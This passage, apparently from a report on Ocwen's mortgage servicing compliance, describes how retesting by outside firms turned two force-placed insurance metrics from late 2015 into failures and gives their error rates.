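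The group's work again missed failures in the last quarter of 2015. After the outside firms retested some of the loans, Ocwen changed its results on two metrics to failures. Both concerned force-placed insurance, which a servicer buys at the borrower's expense when the borrower's own policy lapses. On one, the error rate was 24.16%, nearly five times the limit, because notices to condominium owners had inadequate wording about paying for insurance through escrow. On the other, the error rate was 5.14%, or 16 of 311 loans, and Ocwen would have passed with one fewer error.
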